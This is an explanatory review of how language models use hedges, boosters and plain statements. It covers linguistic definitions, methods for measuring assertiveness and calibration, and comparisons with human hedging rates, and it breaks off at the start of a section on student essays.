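# Hedging, epistemic markers and assertive tone in language model outputs

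## Hedges, boosters, evidentials and plain statements

Hedging is the use of words that lower a speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "might", "probably" or "I think". Linguists have studied it in people since the early 1970s, in settings from intensive-care wards to physics journals. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude also hedge. They also write "definitely" and "without a doubt", and very often they state an answer without any such marker. Over the last several years, researchers have measured how often this wording appears and how closely it corresponds to the reliability of the answer.

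Suppose a user asks an assistant for the capital of Tanzania. The answer is Dodoma, although plenty of people would guess Dar es Salaam, the largest city. The assistant could give the right answer in at least four ways:

- "It's Dodoma."
- "I think it's Dodoma."
- "It's definitely Dodoma."
- "According to Wikipedia, it's Dodoma."

Each answer names the same city and is equally accurate, but the wording conveys different information about the speaker. "I think" signals some doubt, or at least that the speaker would rather not vouch for the answer outright. "Definitely" amounts to a guarantee. "According to Wikipedia" names a source but leaves open how far the speaker trusts it. "It's Dodoma" gives no indication of the speaker's confidence, so the reader has to guess what the lack of a marker means.

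Linguists use the term "epistemic marker" for a word or phrase that shows how committed a speaker is to a claim or where the claim comes from. "I think" is a hedge, "definitely" is a booster, and "according to Wikipedia" is an evidential. An answer without any marker is a plain statement. Many papers on language models call hedges "weakeners" and boosters "strengtheners".

### How a language model comes to write "I think"

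Every assistant runs on a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. It produces the words "I think" in the same way as the word "Dodoma". Nothing in this procedure itself ties "I think" to how probable "Dodoma" was, so any link between them has to come from training.

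*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) outlines the stages of training for models of that period. Developers first produce a base model, which is trained only to predict text. It may continue a question with an answer or with five more questions, because both patterns occur in the text it learned from. Developers then train it on examples of instructions with good responses, so that it learns to respond as an assistant. In the next stage, preference training, raters, who may be people or other AI systems, compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict those choices, and developers train the assistant further toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters judge the whole answer, including its tone, so the assistant can learn their preference for firm or cautious wording as well as their preference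 for accuracy.

Many current assistants are reasoning models, which write out working text, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. A trace might contain "wait, maybe it's Dar es Salaam" while the answer reads "The capital is Dodoma." Researchers can count markers in either place, and the counts may differ.

### Wording, confidence and correctness

The claim that an assistant "sounds too sure" can mean several things, and telling them apart requires three separate measurements. Decisiveness is how sure a claim sounds from its wording alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. Intrinsic confidence is an estimate of how sure the model itself is. Researchers can get this estimate by asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the model gives the same answer, by reading the token probabilities, or by examining the model's internal activations. Correctness is whether the answer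 is right.

Any two of these can agree while the remaining one differs, as some invented results for the Tanzania question show.

| Answer | Cities named in 20 repeats | Wording | Model | Answer is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's definitely Dar es Salaam." | Dar es Salaam 20 | Sure | Sure | Wrong |
| "It's definitely Dodoma." | Dodoma 11, Dar es Salaam 9 | Sure | Unsure | Right |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's Dodoma." | Dodoma 20 | Unsure | Sure | Right |

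The wording of the confident answer about Dar es Salaam fits the model's state, but that state is wrong. "It's definitely Dodoma" is a lucky guess, worded confidently. In the last row, the model has the right answer every time, but the wording doesn't show it.

Two terms name the relations between these quantities. Faithfulness is agreement between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence, whether or not the answer is right. Linguistic calibration is agreement between how sure the wording sounds and how often the answer is right. If *d* stands for decisiveness, a perfectly calibrated model satisfies

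P(correct | *d*) = *d*

for every value of *d*. Of a hundred answers whose wording scores 0.9, about ninety should be right, and about ten should be wrong. One confident error is therefore no proof of bad calibration, which only shows up across many answers. Faithfulness is different in that a researcher can compare *d* with the intrinsic confidence *c* for a single answer. If *d* equals *c* throughout, and *c* itself matches the rate of correct answers, then the wording will be calibrated too. But a model can be faithful and badly calibrated at once when its inner confidence is misplaced.

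Earlier work had proposed raising the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of tokens, to bring a preference-trained model's probabilities back in line with its accuracy. In a small 2024 experiment, Zhou and colleagues turned the temperature up to its maximum, and the models still favored boosters over hedges. They concluded that calibrating a model's probabilities and calibrating its language are separate problems.

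Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues (2025), in *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings*, labeled 4,987 Hebrew sentences from Israel's parliament for "factuality", meaning whether a sentence presents its content as fact, possibility or something imagined. They warn against confusing this with truth, since "The capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam" has high factuality but is false. Part of their scheme comes from earlier work that grades claims as certain, probable or possible, and as positive or negative. This gives six values, and a seventh covers claims that fit none of them. A negative claim can be made with full commitment ("It isn't Dar es Salaam") or hedged ("It probably isn't").

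### What linguists have meant by a hedge

The term "hedge" originally had a different meaning. Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, defined hedges as "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". He drew on psychological experiments in which people ranked animals by how good an example of a bird they were, with robins at the top, chickens and penguins lower down, and bats near the bottom. He argued that if membership in a category comes in degrees, so does the truth of a sentence like "a penguin is a bird". He used fuzzy set theory, which gives each thing a degree of membership between 0 and 1, and treated hedges as operations on that number.

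Lakoff roughly estimated, for example, that an American man of 6'1" was tall to degree 0.95 and "very tall" to degree 0.8. "Very" lowers the number because it sets a stricter standard. "Sort of" raises the value for people of middling height and lowers it sharply for people who are really tall. Similarly, it is true that a chicken is "sort of" a bird, but false to say the same of a robin, because a robin plainly is a bird. Other hedges pick out particular criteria. Lakoff considered Richard Nixon "technically" a Quaker, but not a Quaker "strictly speaking", because Nixon met the formal definition but lacked the religious and ethical outlook.

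This account differs from later usage in two ways. Lakoff's list includes "very", "really" and "literally", which nobody studying AI assistants would now count as expressions of doubt. His hedges also concern how well a thing fits a word, so a speaker can be completely certain that a tomato is sort of a vegetable.

A decade later, Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982) gave the speaker's doubt its own category in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, a study of doctors in a pediatric intensive-care unit. Their scheme divides hedges into approximators and shields. Approximators change the content of the claim and include rounders, such as "about" in "about forty", and adaptors, such as "somewhat" or "sort of". Shields change the speaker's relation to the claim but not its content. A plausibility shield, such as "I think", expresses personal doubt, and an attribution shield, such as "according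 to her mother", attributes the claim to somebody else. Gribanova and Gaidukova later applied the scheme to interviews and political speeches in *Hedging in different types of discourse*.

The difference affects who counts as right. Suppose a doctor says that a child weighs about forty pounds, and a colleague says "I think she weighs forty pounds." If the scale reads 41, the doctor's statement is true and the colleague's is false, though guarded. Shields such as "I think" are more relevant to research on language models, which usually has to mark answers right or wrong. An assistant that writes "about 68,000 people live there" may be entirely sure of its approximate figure.

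In *Hedged testimony*, the philosopher van Elswyk gives a more exact account of what a shield does. He starts from the hypothesis that a speaker who uses a bare declarative sentence signals that they know its content. A hedge suspends that signal and indicates that the speaker's position is weaker than knowledge. This explains why "I know it's Dodoma" cannot be a hedge, even though it has the same grammar as "I think it's Dodoma". The account also allows speakers to hedge to different degrees. Anything probable is also possible, but not the other way round, so "possibly" can hedge more than "probably".

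On this account, whether a phrase hedges depends partly on the conversation around it. "I think" weakens an answer to "What is the capital of Tanzania?" but not an answer to "What do you think the capital is?", which asks for the speaker's opinion. A program that counts occurrences of "I think" will treat both replies alike.

The applied linguist Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, defines a hedge in academic writing as any device that shows either a lack of commitment to a claim's truth or a wish not to express that commitment categorically. The second half of the definition covers writers who are privately sure. Hyland finds three reasons to hedge in research articles. A hedge such as "X may cause Y" can be the most precise statement of what is known. It can also protect the writer from embarrassment if Y turns out to have another cause, and it can show respect for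 readers by leaving them room to weigh the claim. He adds that it is often impossible to identify one motive for a given example.

Boosters do the opposite, raising the writer's commitment to a claim with words such as "undoubtedly" or "certainly". In this tradition, hedges and boosters both belong to a larger category called metadiscourse, which Hyland (2017) defines in *Metadiscourse* as "the commentary on a text made by its producer". The category also includes words that organize a text, such as "first", "therefore" and "in conclusion", most of which have nothing to do with certainty.

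Evidentials, such as "I heard", "I saw" and "according to the census", mark where information came from. Some languages express the source of a claim through grammar, while English mostly relies on separate phrases. Citing a source can make a speaker seem more or less committed to a claim. "Rumor has it" and "the latest census shows" both attribute a claim to an outside source, but the second makes it sound much more reliable.

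### A typology for language models

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, combined these ideas for use with language models. They collected phrases from Prince's work, crowd workers and their own brainstorming, and settled on fifty templates, which are sentence openings that lead into an answer. They coded each template for whether it weakens or strengthens the claim, whether it contains a plausibility shield, an evidential, a factive verb or a first-person pronoun, and whether it mentions a source. A factive verb, such as "know" or "realize", presupposes that what follows is true, so "He realizes Madrid is the capital of France" sounds wrong, while "He believes Madrid is the capital of France" does not.

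| Type of marker | Coded as | Examples among the templates |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility shield | Weakener | "Maybe it's", "I think it's" |
| Evidential, no identified source | Mostly weakener | "I've heard it's", "Allegedly it's" |
| Evidential, identified source | Weakener or strengthener | "Wikipedia suggests it's", "Two recent studies demonstrate it's" |
| Booster | Strengthener | "Undoubtedly it's", "I'm certain it's" |
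| Factive verb | Strengthener | "We know it's", "We realize it's" |
| No marker | Neither | "It's" |

The collection has 31 weakeners, 18 strengtheners and the plain "It's". Of these 50 templates, 27 count as evidentials, of which 17 are weakeners and 10 are strengtheners. Changing only the verb can change the category, as "Wikipedia says it's" is a weakener and "Wikipedia confirms it's" is a strengthener. The collection has no approximators because the researchers used trivia questions with discrete answers, where "about Paris" makes no sense.

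Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto used the typology to study prompts. They attached each template to questions from four trivia collections, so that the model had to complete a line such as "I'm certain it's...", and compared how often it answered correctly. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was right 47% of the time after weakeners and 40% after strengtheners, and factive verbs accounted for much of the gap. GPT-4, which they tested in 2023, was right 82% of the time after hedges and 79% after boosters. The paper links the lower accuracy after confident openings to the way people use such phrases in the text that models learn from. These are old models in an artificial setup, and the results show how they reacted to markers that someone else supplied, which is little guide to how a current assistant chooses its own.

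Some of the coding is debatable. The table of templates lists "it must be" as factive, although in everyday English "it must be Dodoma" often conveys a deduction by someone who does not know. The same table lists "I vaguely remember it's" as non-factive, but a footnote describes it as the one factive verb among the weakeners. A reader who trusts Wikipedia might well find "Wikipedia says it's Dodoma" more convincing than a bare "It's Dodoma", in which case the label "weakener" is wrong for that reader. Treating evidentials as a separate class, and then asking whether each one raises or lowers commitment, avoids deciding this in advance.

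### Hard cases

These categories are harder to apply to real answers than they look in a table. For example, "may" gives permission in "You may take these tablets with food" but is a hedge in "This may be an allergic reaction". Goldin and colleagues make a similar distinction in their scheme between epistemic stance, which concerns knowledge or estimation, and effective stance, which concerns the speaker's attitude toward what happens. Some sentences are still hard to classify. A pharmacist who says "these tablets may cause drowsiness" might be quite sure that the drug makes some patients drowsy and others not, and be uncertain only about which patients.

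The same problem affects words such as "often", "sometimes" and "many", all of which Goldin's scheme lists as hedges. They would not qualify under van Elswyk's criterion, because they narrow what the speaker asserts without changing how strongly the speaker asserts it. For example, "It often rains in Bergen" is a firm claim about frequent rain. Studies that use the wider list will report more hedging in the same text.

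"However" marks a contrast and belongs to metadiscourse, but it does not lower commitment to either of the claims it connects. "Dar es Salaam is the largest city. However, the capital is Dodoma" consists of two plain statements. The word tends to appear near hedges because writers use it to introduce qualifications, so a careless count could include it among them.

"Studies suggest" combines a vague evidential, "studies", with a hedge, "suggest". Hyland discusses similar phrases, such as "thermodynamic data suggest", in which the writer attributes a judgment to an inanimate source and so keeps some distance from it. Replacing "suggest" with "demonstrate" removes that distance. An evidential marks only a claimed source, and a language model can produce the phrase without any particular study behind it. Zhou and colleagues raised this concern in 2023 about their own templates, some of the best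 of which attributed answers to Wikipedia that nobody had looked up there.

Politeness is probably the most troublesome case, because people can use the same words to be polite as to express real doubt. Someone who writes "I think this should work for you" on a programming forum may have already tested the solution. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto hand-coded a sample of such posts and found 25 that used "I think" to give an instruction or correction politely.

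Recent work on conversational receptiveness, meaning language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view, focuses on this social use. Receptive language includes hedging, along with acknowledging the other person's perspective, stressing points of agreement and framing things positively. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite Reddit comments in a more receptive style. The original comments told people that they had behaved badly. Receptiveness rose by 1.5 standard deviations, but the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, so a response can become much softer without changing its conclusion. Because the rewrites changed several features together, we can't tell from this experiment how much of the softening came from hedges.

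The paper's example of a user who likes a bad poem shows how little a reader can infer from "I think" alone. The receptive reply acknowledges the user's taste and continues "However, I think it has important flaws". The dismissive reply is "I think the poem is bad, and you are wrong to like it." Both contain "I think", and neither leaves much doubt about the speaker's opinion.

A disclaimer is a general notice about the speaker or the answer. An assistant might explain the dose of a common painkiller in four plain sentences and finish with "I am not a doctor, so please consult a professional." The notice doesn't weaken any particular claim in the answer, including the dose. Van Elswyk makes the same point about human prefaces such as "don't hold me to this", which try to limit the speaker's responsibility without removing the signal that the speaker knows. A hedge, in contrast, attaches to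 a particular claim. The 2023 template "I'm not an expert but maybe it's" opens like a disclaimer, but the whole phrase works as a hedge because "maybe" ties the doubt to the answer that follows. If researchers counted every closing notice as a hedge, they would overstate the doubt expressed by an assistant that adds the same notice to all its medical answers.

Abstention means declining to answer or asking for missing information. "I don't know" makes no claim about Tanzania, so it has nothing to hedge. Some published counts include such phrases as hedges anyway. Zhou and colleagues (2024) listed "I don't know" (804 occurrences) and "I cannot provide a definitive answer" (1,931) among the weakeners. There is a case for this, because such phrases can lead into an answer, as in "I don't know, maybe it's Dodoma", but the label is misleading when no answer follows. An assistant that declined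 every question it was unsure of and answered the rest plainly would have no hedges, yet it could still be handling its uncertainty well.

"I'm fairly certain" lies between a booster and a hedge, because "certain" raises commitment and "fairly" lowers it somewhat. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues put such phrases in a separate category, "weakened strengtheners", and their experiment with human readers supports this choice. They showed 25 people in the United States questions about obscure capital cities, with only the opening words of an AI agent's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the agent or look the answer up. Participants relied on the agent 96% of the time when its answer began "I am certain it's" and 64% of the time when it began "I'm fairly certain it's". Researchers can give the phrase a middle value on a scale of decisiveness, but must put it on one side if they sort phrases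 only into hedges and boosters.

The same experiment also tested plain statements, which the 2023 typology coded as neither weak nor strong. On average, participants relied on boosted openings 89.4% of the time, on plain ones 86.3% and on hedged ones 9.5%. An answer with no marker had almost the same effect as one that began with "I'm sure", as van Elswyk's hypothesis about bare sentences would predict. Plain statements themselves signal confidence and are its most common form, so a study that measures overconfidence only by words like "definitely" will miss them.

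## How hedging and assertiveness are measured

The easiest way to measure hedging in a text is to count the hedges from a fixed list and divide by the text's length. Later methods also account for grammar, context and how readers perceive a sentence. These methods can give very different results for the same answer, so a published hedging rate means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

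### Word lists

Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, counted hedges and boosters in 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. Their hedges include "may", "suggest" and "likely", and their boosters include "clearly", "demonstrate" and "show". The papers total 115.5 million words, which a program can easily process with the same results every time. But the researchers warn that their lists only record whether a marker is present, not how it functions in context. A hedge inside a quotation is counted as the paper's own. Similarly, "may" in "Participants may leave at any time" counts as a hedge, and "show" in "We show participants a map" counts as a booster.

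Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025), in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, combined the two counts into a single score:

confidence = (certainty cues − hedging cues) / number of tokens

One study used a score in which hedges and boosters cancel out, and applied it to 7,500 simulated discussions where language models worked out labels for online comments. The researchers state that the score only approximates how assertive the language reads and doesn't measure true certainty. Even as an approximation it is flawed, because an answer with three hedges and three boosters scores zero, the same as an answer with none, although readers tend to treat plain statements almost like boosted ones. The score also depends on which text is included. DeepSeek's model scored as the most prone to hedging, but the researchers had left its reasoning text in the output, and they think this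 may partly explain the result.

Lists also differ widely in content. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models abandon a correct answer after reading an argument for a wrong one, and used word lists to describe the answers. Fifteen of the 25 entries in its hedge list mark contrast or concession, such as "however", "but", "while" and "despite", and do not lower commitment to a claim. The list leaves out "I think", "probably" and "likely". The answer "It's probably Dodoma, I think" would count as having no hedges, while "Dar es Salaam is bigger, but the capital is Dodoma" would count as having one. The paper's list of confidence words includes "therefore", "thus" and "hence", which connect steps of an argument.

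The matching rule also adds errors. Nikeghbal and colleagues searched for each entry as a string of letters, ignoring capitals. Taken literally, this rule finds "but" in "attribute", "though" in "thought" and "thus" in "enthusiasm", and it counts "although" twice because "though" is a separate entry.

Which words count as hedges affects what the results mean. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that models were more likely to abandon an answer if their original reply had a high density of hedges. The models may have been unsure from the start, or the questions may have had several plausible options, which a reply would naturally compare using "but" and "while". The researchers call their word lists lightweight proxies and present the result only as a correlation.

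### Patterns taken from model outputs

A general list of hedges will miss the stock phrases of AI assistants, so Zhou, Hwang and colleagues built their list of patterns from what the models wrote. This let them count "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which a list of words like "may" and "perhaps" would not catch.

Patterns for counting hedges fit the models whose outputs they were collected from. If a newer model expresses the same doubt in a new phrase, the count will wrongly show a fall in hedging. The patterns will also skew comparisons with human writers, because they will catch more of the models' hedges than the humans'. Somebody still has to classify each phrase as hedging or assertive, which is hard for phrases like "I don't know".

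### The scope of a hedge

Counting hedge words doesn't show which claim a hedge applies to. In the sentence "The drug lowers blood pressure and may cause dizziness," the count is one hedge in nine words, which doesn't show that the claim about dizziness is hedged and the claim about blood pressure is not.

Computational linguists call the part of a sentence that a hedge applies to its scope. BioScope, a 2008 collection of medical and biological texts, marks both the hedging word and its scope. In the phrase "may cause dizziness", the hedging word is "may" and the scope is the whole phrase. The organizers of CoNLL-2010, a public competition, asked teams to build programs that could find hedges and their scope. Such a program first decides whether a word like "may" is a hedge in a given sentence, which rules out cases where it gives permission. It then uses the sentence's grammar to find where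 the scope starts and ends.

Scope annotation lets a researcher report the share of claims that are hedged, which is closer to what readers care about than a rate per thousand words. But the annotation stops at the end of the sentence. If an assistant makes three plain claims and then adds "I'm not certain about any of this", the doubt applies to all three, but none is counted as hedged. The annotation also doesn't record how strong a hedge is, so "might cause dizziness" and "very probably causes dizziness" both count as one hedged claim. Claims outside the scope of a hedge all go into a single category, whether the writer stated them plainly or added "definitely".

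### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from examples that people have labeled, so it can use context in a way that a list of hedge words can't. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (Paige, Soubki and colleagues, 2024) uses transcripts of people retelling a Road Runner cartoon from memory. In these transcripts, "just" is a hedge in "he just jolts away" but not where it means "only", and "like" is a hedge unless it is a verb or makes a comparison. One of the researchers labeled all 5,508 lines and found hedges in 1,424 of them.

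The researchers then trained BERT, a small, older language model, to label each word as starting a hedge, continuing one or lying outside one. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of flagged words that are hedges with the share of hedges found. A perfect score is 1. BERT scored 0.908, while GPT-4o, a far larger OpenAI model given only an instruction and a few examples, scored 0.712 at best. GPT-4o found most of the hedges, but almost four in ten of the words it flagged were not hedges under the researchers' coding rules. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might do better from instructions alone.

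BERT's high score shows that it learned one particular set of rules, under which the "-y" in "circley" is a hedge and "um" is not. Those rules suit people describing a cartoon aloud, but a classifier trained on such speech would need new examples before anyone could trust it to identify hedges in an assistant's answer about tax law.

### How far people agree

Every trained classifier depends on human labels, so it matters whether the people who supply them agree. Researchers often measure this with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

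κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If raters agree on 60% of items and would have agreed on 40% by guessing, kappa is 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

In the cartoon study, a trained assistant relabeled about a tenth of the transcripts, and kappa was 0.985. People can evidently agree on where the hedges are if they share detailed rules, but agreeing on how strong a marker is seems much harder. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked three crowdworkers per language to sort GPT-4o's expressions of certainty into weak, moderate and strong. Kappa was 0.45 for English, 0.44 for French, 0.38 for German, 0.37 for Japanese and 0.26 for Mandarin. The raters mostly agreed on weak expressions but disagreed about the line between moderate and strong. Rathi and colleagues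 suggest that kappa was lowest for Mandarin because the answers contained few weak expressions, which left mainly the difficult cases.

The researchers then trained a separate classifier for each of the three raters and took a majority vote. On average, a classifier matched its own rater's labels 78.13% of the time, slightly less often than the researchers would expect from a human. This approach lets them label far more text than they could pay people to read. However, the 78.13% figure measures agreement with a single rater, and the raters often disagreed with each other.

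### A measure trained on ratings of assertiveness

Sorting expressions into three groups discards a lot of detail, and it only works for text that contains an expression to sort. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, asked people to rate whole passages instead. Their dataset has 800 texts from five sources: arguments by people and language models, newspaper comments, posts from a Reddit forum where users try to change each other's minds, statements about scientific findings, and explanations by the model Llama 3 of whether political claims are true. Fourteen coders rated assertiveness from 0, for hesitant or non-committal language, to 10, for language that leaves no room for doubt. The correlation between a single coder's ratings and the average rating was around 0.7, and ranged from 0.495 to 0.813. (A correlation is 1 if two sets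 of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 if they are unrelated.)

Ghafouri and colleagues then trained GPT-4o to predict the ratings. Its error was less than half that of two earlier methods, one based on a list of epistemic words and the other on a smaller model trained on science writing. To see if it would work on unfamiliar material, they trained it on four of the sources and tested it on the fifth. Its error was lowest on the Reddit posts (0.94) and highest on the explanations by Llama 3 (1.42), which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it on AI assistants. In March 2025 they added results for an open model, Llama 3.2 11B, whose error was lower on average and varied little between sources.

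As a further check on the GPT-4o measure, 467 people in the United States gave 1,868 ratings of explanations written by GPT models. Each explanation existed in three versions: the original, a less assertive one and a more assertive one. The correlation between the measure's ranking and people's ranking was 0.593 across all the texts, but 0.400 within the original versions, 0.372 within the more assertive ones and only 0.048 within the less assertive ones. Much of the overall correlation comes from the measure's ability to separate less assertive versions from more assertive ones. Among the less assertive texts, which matter most in a study of hedging, it gave almost no information about which ones people found more cautious.

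Some individual scores also look odd. In the paper's examples, an explanation that begins "Donald Trump did indeed suggest" has an assertiveness score of 0.0, while one that lists four reasons why a claim about hospital costs is hard to verify has a score of 0.68.

### Language models as judges

Researchers can also prompt a language model to score how assertive a text sounds, without training one for the task. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, a study of reasoning traces, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to score decisiveness from 0 to 1. Their prompt defines assertiveness, ranks a few hedges (for instance, "almost certain" above "very good chance") and gives a series of scored examples. One example, "The answer is 100", is scored 1.0, so the model learns to treat plain statements as decisive, which a word list cannot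 do.

The prompt instructs the judge to give the maximum decisiveness score to an answer that "punts the question", so its example "not enough information" scores 1.0. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues count similar phrases as weakeners, so a model that often declines to answer would look decisive in one study and uncertain in the other. The prompt's examples are also somewhat inconsistent. A sentence with "probably" scores 0.689 and one with "likely" scores 0.267, although elsewhere in the paper the two words have almost the same value (0.69 and 0.71).

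Gani and colleagues first tested the judge on 300 short factual answers, each with an added hedge that people had rated in a survey. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.884 with the human ratings. This is high, but the prompt already ranks several of the hedges, so the test partly measures whether the judge can follow its instructions. The second test used 759 longer passages from the dataset of Ghafouri and colleagues, which are closer to most assistant answers, and the correlation fell to 0.629. Squaring the correlations shows that the judge's scores account for about 78% of the variation in human ratings for the short answers and 40% for the longer passages.

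The weaker figure doesn't necessarily mean the judge is flawed. Individual human coders reached only about 0.7 against the average on the same dataset, and two were at 0.63 or lower, not counting the outlier at 0.495. People seem to find it hard to give a single score to a paragraph that is firm in some places and tentative in others.

The choice of judge and the way it receives the texts can matter more than the wording of the prompt. When Gani and colleagues sent short answers to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper version, its correlation with human ratings was 0.436 if they sent the answers one at a time and 0.827 if they sent twenty at once. For the full version, the correlation barely changed, from 0.872 to 0.884. Gani and colleagues also had to pick a new judge and repeat the validation because Gemini 2.0 Flash, which an earlier study had used, was being retired.

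### A range of readings for each hedge

The methods above give a text a single label or number, even though readers disagree about what hedges mean. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, built a lexicon that represents each hedge by a spread of values from 0 to 1, using a Beta distribution, whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. The mean, α / (α + β), is the confidence an average reader would take from the phrase. The sum α + β, called the concentration, is higher when readers agree more closely.

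As an invented example, suppose the probabilities readers assign to two phrases follow beta distributions, both with a mean of 0.7. The first has α = 14 and β = 6, which gives a standard deviation of 0.10, so most readers would place the phrase between about 0.6 and 0.8. The second has α = 1.4 and β = 0.6, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.26, so some readers would take the phrase as near certainty and others as a coin toss. A lexicon with one number per phrase would score the two the same, but the first is the better choice for a writer who wants to be understood.

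To create an entry for a hedge, Yeh and colleagues had a language model work it into 20 sentences whose truth nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home." Three other models then each scored every sentence three times for how confident it sounded, giving up to 180 scores per hedge. The researchers fitted a Beta distribution to these scores.

The "readers" in the lexicon are three fairly small language models. Their average scores match human judgment quite well, with a correlation of 0.845 on statements that people had rated in an earlier study. But the models' prompt included human ratings of hedges from that same study, which makes the test easier. The reported correlations also don't show whether the spread of scores is right. The phrases on which the models disagree, or on which one model's scores vary between runs, may not be the ones people disagree about. The approach seems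 sound to me only where human data support it, and there are no such data for the spread.

### The same answer scored three ways

Suppose someone asks an assistant why their bread didn't rise, and it answers:

"Your yeast was dead. The flour was fine, but the water was too hot. You may use the same recipe again. Cold milk slows the dough, while warm milk might help it rise."

The table applies three methods to this invented answer. The judge's scores are illustrative and do not come from a real model.

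| Method | What it picks up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Word list of Nikeghbal and colleagues | "but", "may", "while", "might" | 4 hedges in 34 words |
| Scope | "might help it rise" | 1 of 5 claims hedged |
| Judge, sentence by sentence | 1.0, 0.95, 0.9, 0.6 | Average decisiveness 0.86 |

The word list rates this answer as heavily hedged because three of its four sentences contain markers. The scope method counts only one hedge, since "but" and "while" mark contrasts and "may" gives permission. That hedge applies to a side remark about milk. The judge gives the plain diagnosis in the first sentence full marks for firmness, so it rates the answer as firm overall. If the yeast was actually fine, that diagnosis misleads the user, and the other two methods detect no markers in it.

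Suppose the assistant adds "I'm only guessing, though." The word-list count rises by one, but only because of "though". The scope method still treats "Your yeast was dead" as unhedged. A judge that reads the whole answer would probably lower its score substantially, while one that reads each sentence separately would still give the first sentence 1.0.

### What a study needs to report

To compare two hedging rates, a reader needs each study's full word list and matching rule, or its full coding rules or prompt. If a language model judged the texts, the reader also needs the exact model, its settings and the number of texts per request. Each study should show how well its method matches human judgments on text of the same kind and length, since a good result on one-line answers doesn't show that the method works on paragraphs.

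The measured rate of hedging also depends on the unit of counting. If one assistant uses one hedge in every 20-word answer and another uses one in every 200-word answer, both hedge in 100% of their answers, but the first uses ten times as many hedges per word. Studies should therefore report the unit (word, sentence, claim or answer) and the average answer length along with the rate.

Studies also need to say how they handled reasoning traces, quotations, disclaimers and abstentions. Abstentions can be hard to score consistently even within one study. Yeh and colleagues prompted their scoring models to give a score near 100 to a sentence that firmly points out that there is too little information, and a score near 0 to one that contains "random guesses or abstention". "There isn't enough information to answer" arguably fits both descriptions.

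A study has to report whether the researchers prompted the models to hedge. Rathi and colleagues gave each model ten sample answers, all with an expression of certainty or uncertainty, because models rarely produce such expressions unprompted. Their percentages show which markers a model uses when prompted to include one, and cannot be compared with a count of how often it hedges in ordinary use.

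## How often assistants hedge compared with people

Most direct comparisons have found fewer hedges in text by language models than in text by people. The size of the gap varies a lot, and on some tasks there is no gap or the models hedge more. The comparisons cover quiz chats, design meetings, student essays and magazine articles, and people also hedge at very different rates across these settings.

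### Quiz chats and design meetings

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) paired people taking an online quiz with a persuader who argued for one of two answers in a live chat. The persuader was another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a follow-up experiment used DeepSeek v3. On about half the questions, the persuader had to argue for the wrong answer. As a share of all words, people used hedges from a word list taken from Hyland's work roughly 40% more often than the two models did.

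The models also wrote much more than people did. Claude averaged 70 words per chat and DeepSeek 51, compared with 14 for people. If the 40% gap applied equally to both models, Claude would have produced about three and a half times as many hedges per chat as a human persuader. The list of hedges is also broad. It includes "would", "should" and "about", so "you should pick New Zealand" counts as a hedged sentence.

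The results for boosters are less clear. Claude used fewer boosters, but the researchers' list includes words such as "so", "right", "too" and "well", which often have nothing to do with certainty. Claude used more "maximizers", such as "absolutely" and "completely". Neither list contains "definitely", which Claude uses repeatedly in the paper's sample chats ("this is definitely The Scream"), so the counts may understate how assertive its messages were.

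Persuasion also rewards assertion. The most successful human persuaders received a £10 bonus, and the models had the same task. Except on forecasting questions, the researchers told every persuader the correct answer, so few hedges from people or models can have expressed real doubt about it. The 40% figure describes how people and models argue a case, which may differ from how they answer a sincere question.

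Khan, D'Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings*, studied a more cooperative task. They took 199 turns by project managers from recorded role-play meetings in which teams designed a remote control. For each turn, they gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, the five preceding turns and asked it for a contribution of one to three sentences. The managers' turns contained 116 hedges and averaged 23.5 words, while Llama's contained 94 hedges and averaged 38.5 words. This works out at about 25 hedges per 1,000 words for the managers and 12 for Llama.

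At least half the turns on each side had no hedge, so the difference came from a minority of turns. When the researchers kept only the 73 pairs of similar length, the difference was no longer statistically significant, although its estimated size did not shrink.

The selection of the human turns is a bigger problem. The researchers used automatic filters to find turns in which a manager was guiding the discussion. A turn could pass if it contained a question, a phrase such as "how might" or, if it was at least twelve words long, a modal verb. "Might" and "could" are both modal verbs and typical hedges, so the filters probably raised the managers' hedge count. Llama's answers did not have to pass these filters. The managers were also speaking, while Llama was writing.

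### Student essays

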